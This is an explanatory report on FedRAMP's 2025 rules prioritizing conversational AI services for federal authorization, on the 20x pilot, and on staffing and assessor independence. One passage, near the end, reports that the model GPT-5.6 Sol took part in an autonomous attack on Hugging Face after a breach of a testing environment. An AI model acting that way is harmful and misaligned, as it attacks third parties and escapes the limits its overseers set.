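On August 12, 2025, the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council wrote to the FedRAMP Board, asking that FedRAMP prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers. GSA called the request urgent. The Board agreed by electronic vote, and new rules took effect on August 18. GSA presented the rules as a response to the Council and as part of Trump's AI Action Plan, and did not mention the 2024 framework.

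In its notice *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, FedRAMP (2025) described its criteria as something the FedRAMP Authorization Act required. The rules cover services that give access to "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers." A service has to meet all five criteria:

- It has business features such as single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time usage data.
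- It keeps customers' data separate. If a model learns from a customer's data, what it learns stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act want it, or the CIO Council specifically recommends it. The CFO Act covers the 24 largest agencies.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with prices already negotiated.
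- It can meet the requirements for a FedRAMP 20x authorization within two months of getting priority.

Providers that thought they qualified were to email the FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman. FedRAMP would help prioritized providers prepare their submissions. After authorization, FedRAMP and the Board would encourage agencies to use the services.

Under the last criterion, AI companies had to use FedRAMP 20x instead of the older process. A 20x provider shows that it meets measurable security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and automates as much of the evidence as it can. The older process relied mostly on written descriptions of security measures. FedRAMP also grants 20x authorizations itself, so the provider does not need an agency sponsor. At the time, 20x was a pilot limited to the Low level, which is for information whose exposure would do limited harm.

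FedRAMP had set August 19 as the last day for submissions to the pilot's first phase, one day after the AI rules took effect. AI services with priority could apply after that date with no deadline, while other companies had to wait for a later phase. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP also limited the second phase to a few groups, including services that met all the AI criteria.

### Comparing the two sets of rules

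| | June 2024 framework | August 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Chat interfaces, coding tools, image generators and general-purpose APIs | Conversational AI for federal workers |
| Number of places | Up to 12 at first | No stated limit |
| Demand | 3 points, with at least one current customer | Five CFO Act agencies, or a CIO Council recommendation |
| Data protection | Customer must opt in before the provider uses government data for general AI training | What a model learns from customer data stays with the customer unless the customer authorizes its release |
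| Security process | The provider's existing path, usually with an agency sponsor | FedRAMP 20x pilot, without a sponsor |
| Deadline | Two windows a year, later rolling applications; none for finishing authorization | None for applying; ready for 20x within two months |

The biggest difference is the security process. In 2024, FedRAMP reviewed prioritized offerings sooner but in the same way as others. In 2025, it also put them through a different and much newer kind of review, and they no longer needed a sponsor.

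The 2025 demand test was harder for companies whose customers were small agencies. Three small commissions could have been enough in 2024 but would not count in 2025, and agencies within one department no longer counted separately. But a recommendation from the CIO Council could replace the whole test, so a company with no federal customers could qualify, which was impossible in 2024.

FedRAMP did not define demand in the new rules either. An agency's interest may have been weak evidence of demand when the product was almost free. In November 2025, for example, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, agreed to charge each agency 25 cents for 18 months (GSA, 2025).

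FedRAMP did not ask for model cards in 2025. Its narrower focus on chat services for office work made it easier to tell whether a product was the right type. A company selling an image generator or a developer-only API had no obvious way to qualify.

Both sets of rules put other companies at much the same disadvantage. GSA acknowledged in 2025 that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

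### Which services got priority

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for organizations, became the first service on FedRAMP's priority list on September 2, 2025. FedRAMP noted that the CIO Council had recommended it and that more than five CFO Act agencies wanted it, which are the two ways to meet the demand test. OpenAI planned to finish its 20x Low authorization by early November.

ChatGPT has been authorized since January 9, 2026, according to FedRAMP's Marketplace, a little over four months after it joined the list. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 accounts for about six weeks of that time, but OpenAI would have needed nearly three months even without it. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* gives January 2025 as the date of the first authorization, which is probably an error, since FedRAMP didn't begin its review until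 September 2025.

The first authorization was almost certainly at the Low level. OpenAI had applied for Low, and GSA wrote in a blog post at the end of December, *AI in Action* (2025), that it expected to complete its first three prioritized AI authorizations at that level in January. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had reached Moderate, the next level up.

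GSA announced on November 19, 2025, that Perplexity was the second service to get priority. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) calls this "prioritized authorization," but Perplexity was not yet authorized. It received its Low authorization on February 1, 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* entry on the Marketplace.

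The third service that GSA expected in January was probably Google's Gemini for Government. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry lists an authorization dated January 21, 2026, also at the Low level. The timing and type of product fit, but neither GSA nor FedRAMP is known to have named it as a prioritized service.

It is unclear whether the AI rules still operate. FedRAMP's changelog, which runs to December 3, 2026, has no entry ending them, but this is weak evidence that they remain in force because the changelog has no entry for Perplexity's priority either. The rules have lost most of their practical value. They admit companies to a pilot that has since finished, and in June 2026 FedRAMP moved the pilot's documents to the legacy part of its website. On August 31, it opened 20x to all providers at the levels equivalent to Low and Moderate, with no sponsor required, as Coalfire's *FedRAMP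 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) explains. An AI company can now apply without getting priority first.

### What FedRAMP 20x did by itself

FedRAMP 20x was producing authorizations before the AI rules existed. *FedRAMP 20x: Four Months In and Authorizing* (FedRAMP, 2025) lists the first four companies to receive one, all in July 2025: Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. By the end of September, FedRAMP had granted 13, none of them to a service on the AI priority list. The second phase, at the Moderate level, began in November and had produced eight more authorizations from 14 submissions by March 2026.

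In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Class B corresponds roughly to Low and Class C to Moderate. In June it released the permanent rules for 20x, called the Consolidated Rules for 2026. After that, companies could earn full certifications instead of pilot ones.

Perplexity became the first company to earn a full 20x Class C certification, Will (2026) reported on November 3 in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The certification lets the Department of Agriculture and GSA use Perplexity's enterprise and API products. Priority had helped Perplexity get into the pilot early, and the experience was presumably useful, but any provider could apply for full certification by the time Perplexity earned it.

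Will counted 12 Class B pilot certifications and about 14 at Class C, including ChatGPT's. Probably no more than three of these roughly 26 services had AI priority. Nearly 100 more products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process. Most of the growth in 20x was therefore unrelated to the AI rules. The rules seem to have mattered most for OpenAI and Perplexity, which entered the program while it was closed to most newcomers.

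FedRAMP has admitted that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products. Its Marketplace lists one agency approval for ChatGPT and two for Gemini for Government. Nextgov/FCW reported that by late July 2026, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

Providers also now wait much less to make additions after their first authorization. OpenAI made those models available to federal customers one day after their public release on July 9, under its existing authorization. Under the old significant change process, a major addition could take months. The new models did not need a separate certification because FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, not each model inside it.

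Some people may find that too fast. Nextgov/FCW noted that one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in an autonomous attack on the AI company Hugging Face after a breach of a testing environment. At an industry event on July 23, Waterman said AI developers had to put serious resources into security when building and testing models, and that he did not want careless companies in the federal marketplace. ChatGPT was still certified in November.

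### Staff cuts and paid assessors

FedRAMP made these changes with far fewer people. In September 2025, Waterman said that FedRAMP's $22 million annual budget had been cut in half in January and its headcount had fallen from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*. He hoped to get back to 43 within a year but warned that hiring was difficult and that the shortage would affect what FedRAMP could deliver. Waterman restricted the second phase of 20x partly because the office had lacked the staff to handle all the submissions in the first.

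The office still completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, nearly three times its original target. It cleared the backlog and cut the final review under the older process to less than 30 days. By September 2025, moving to the front of the queue could have saved a company only a few weeks, so the 2024 framework would have lost most of its value even if Trump had left it in place.

FedRAMP got faster partly because the Board let the program's own reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. This makes the evidence from independent assessors more important, because fewer people in government check it closely.

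ProPublica journalists have questioned the assessors' independence. Dudley (2026) pointed out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that cloud companies pay the assessors who evaluate them, which she called a conflict of interest. A strict assessor may lose clients to a more lenient one. A month earlier, Dudley and Burke (2026) had reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft cloud product although Microsoft had never fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. They found failures at every stage of the review.

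FedRAMP also criticized assessments, but not over who pays for them. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that assessors would have to judge a provider's security decisions instead of auditing security measures one by one against a minimum standard. This requires more judgement from firms that the provider still hires, 11 of which took part in the first phase. Gemini for Government seems to be an exception. Google's *FedRAMP overview* lists FedRAMP itself as the independent assessor, which avoids having the provider pay its own assessor but means the same office assesses and approves the service.
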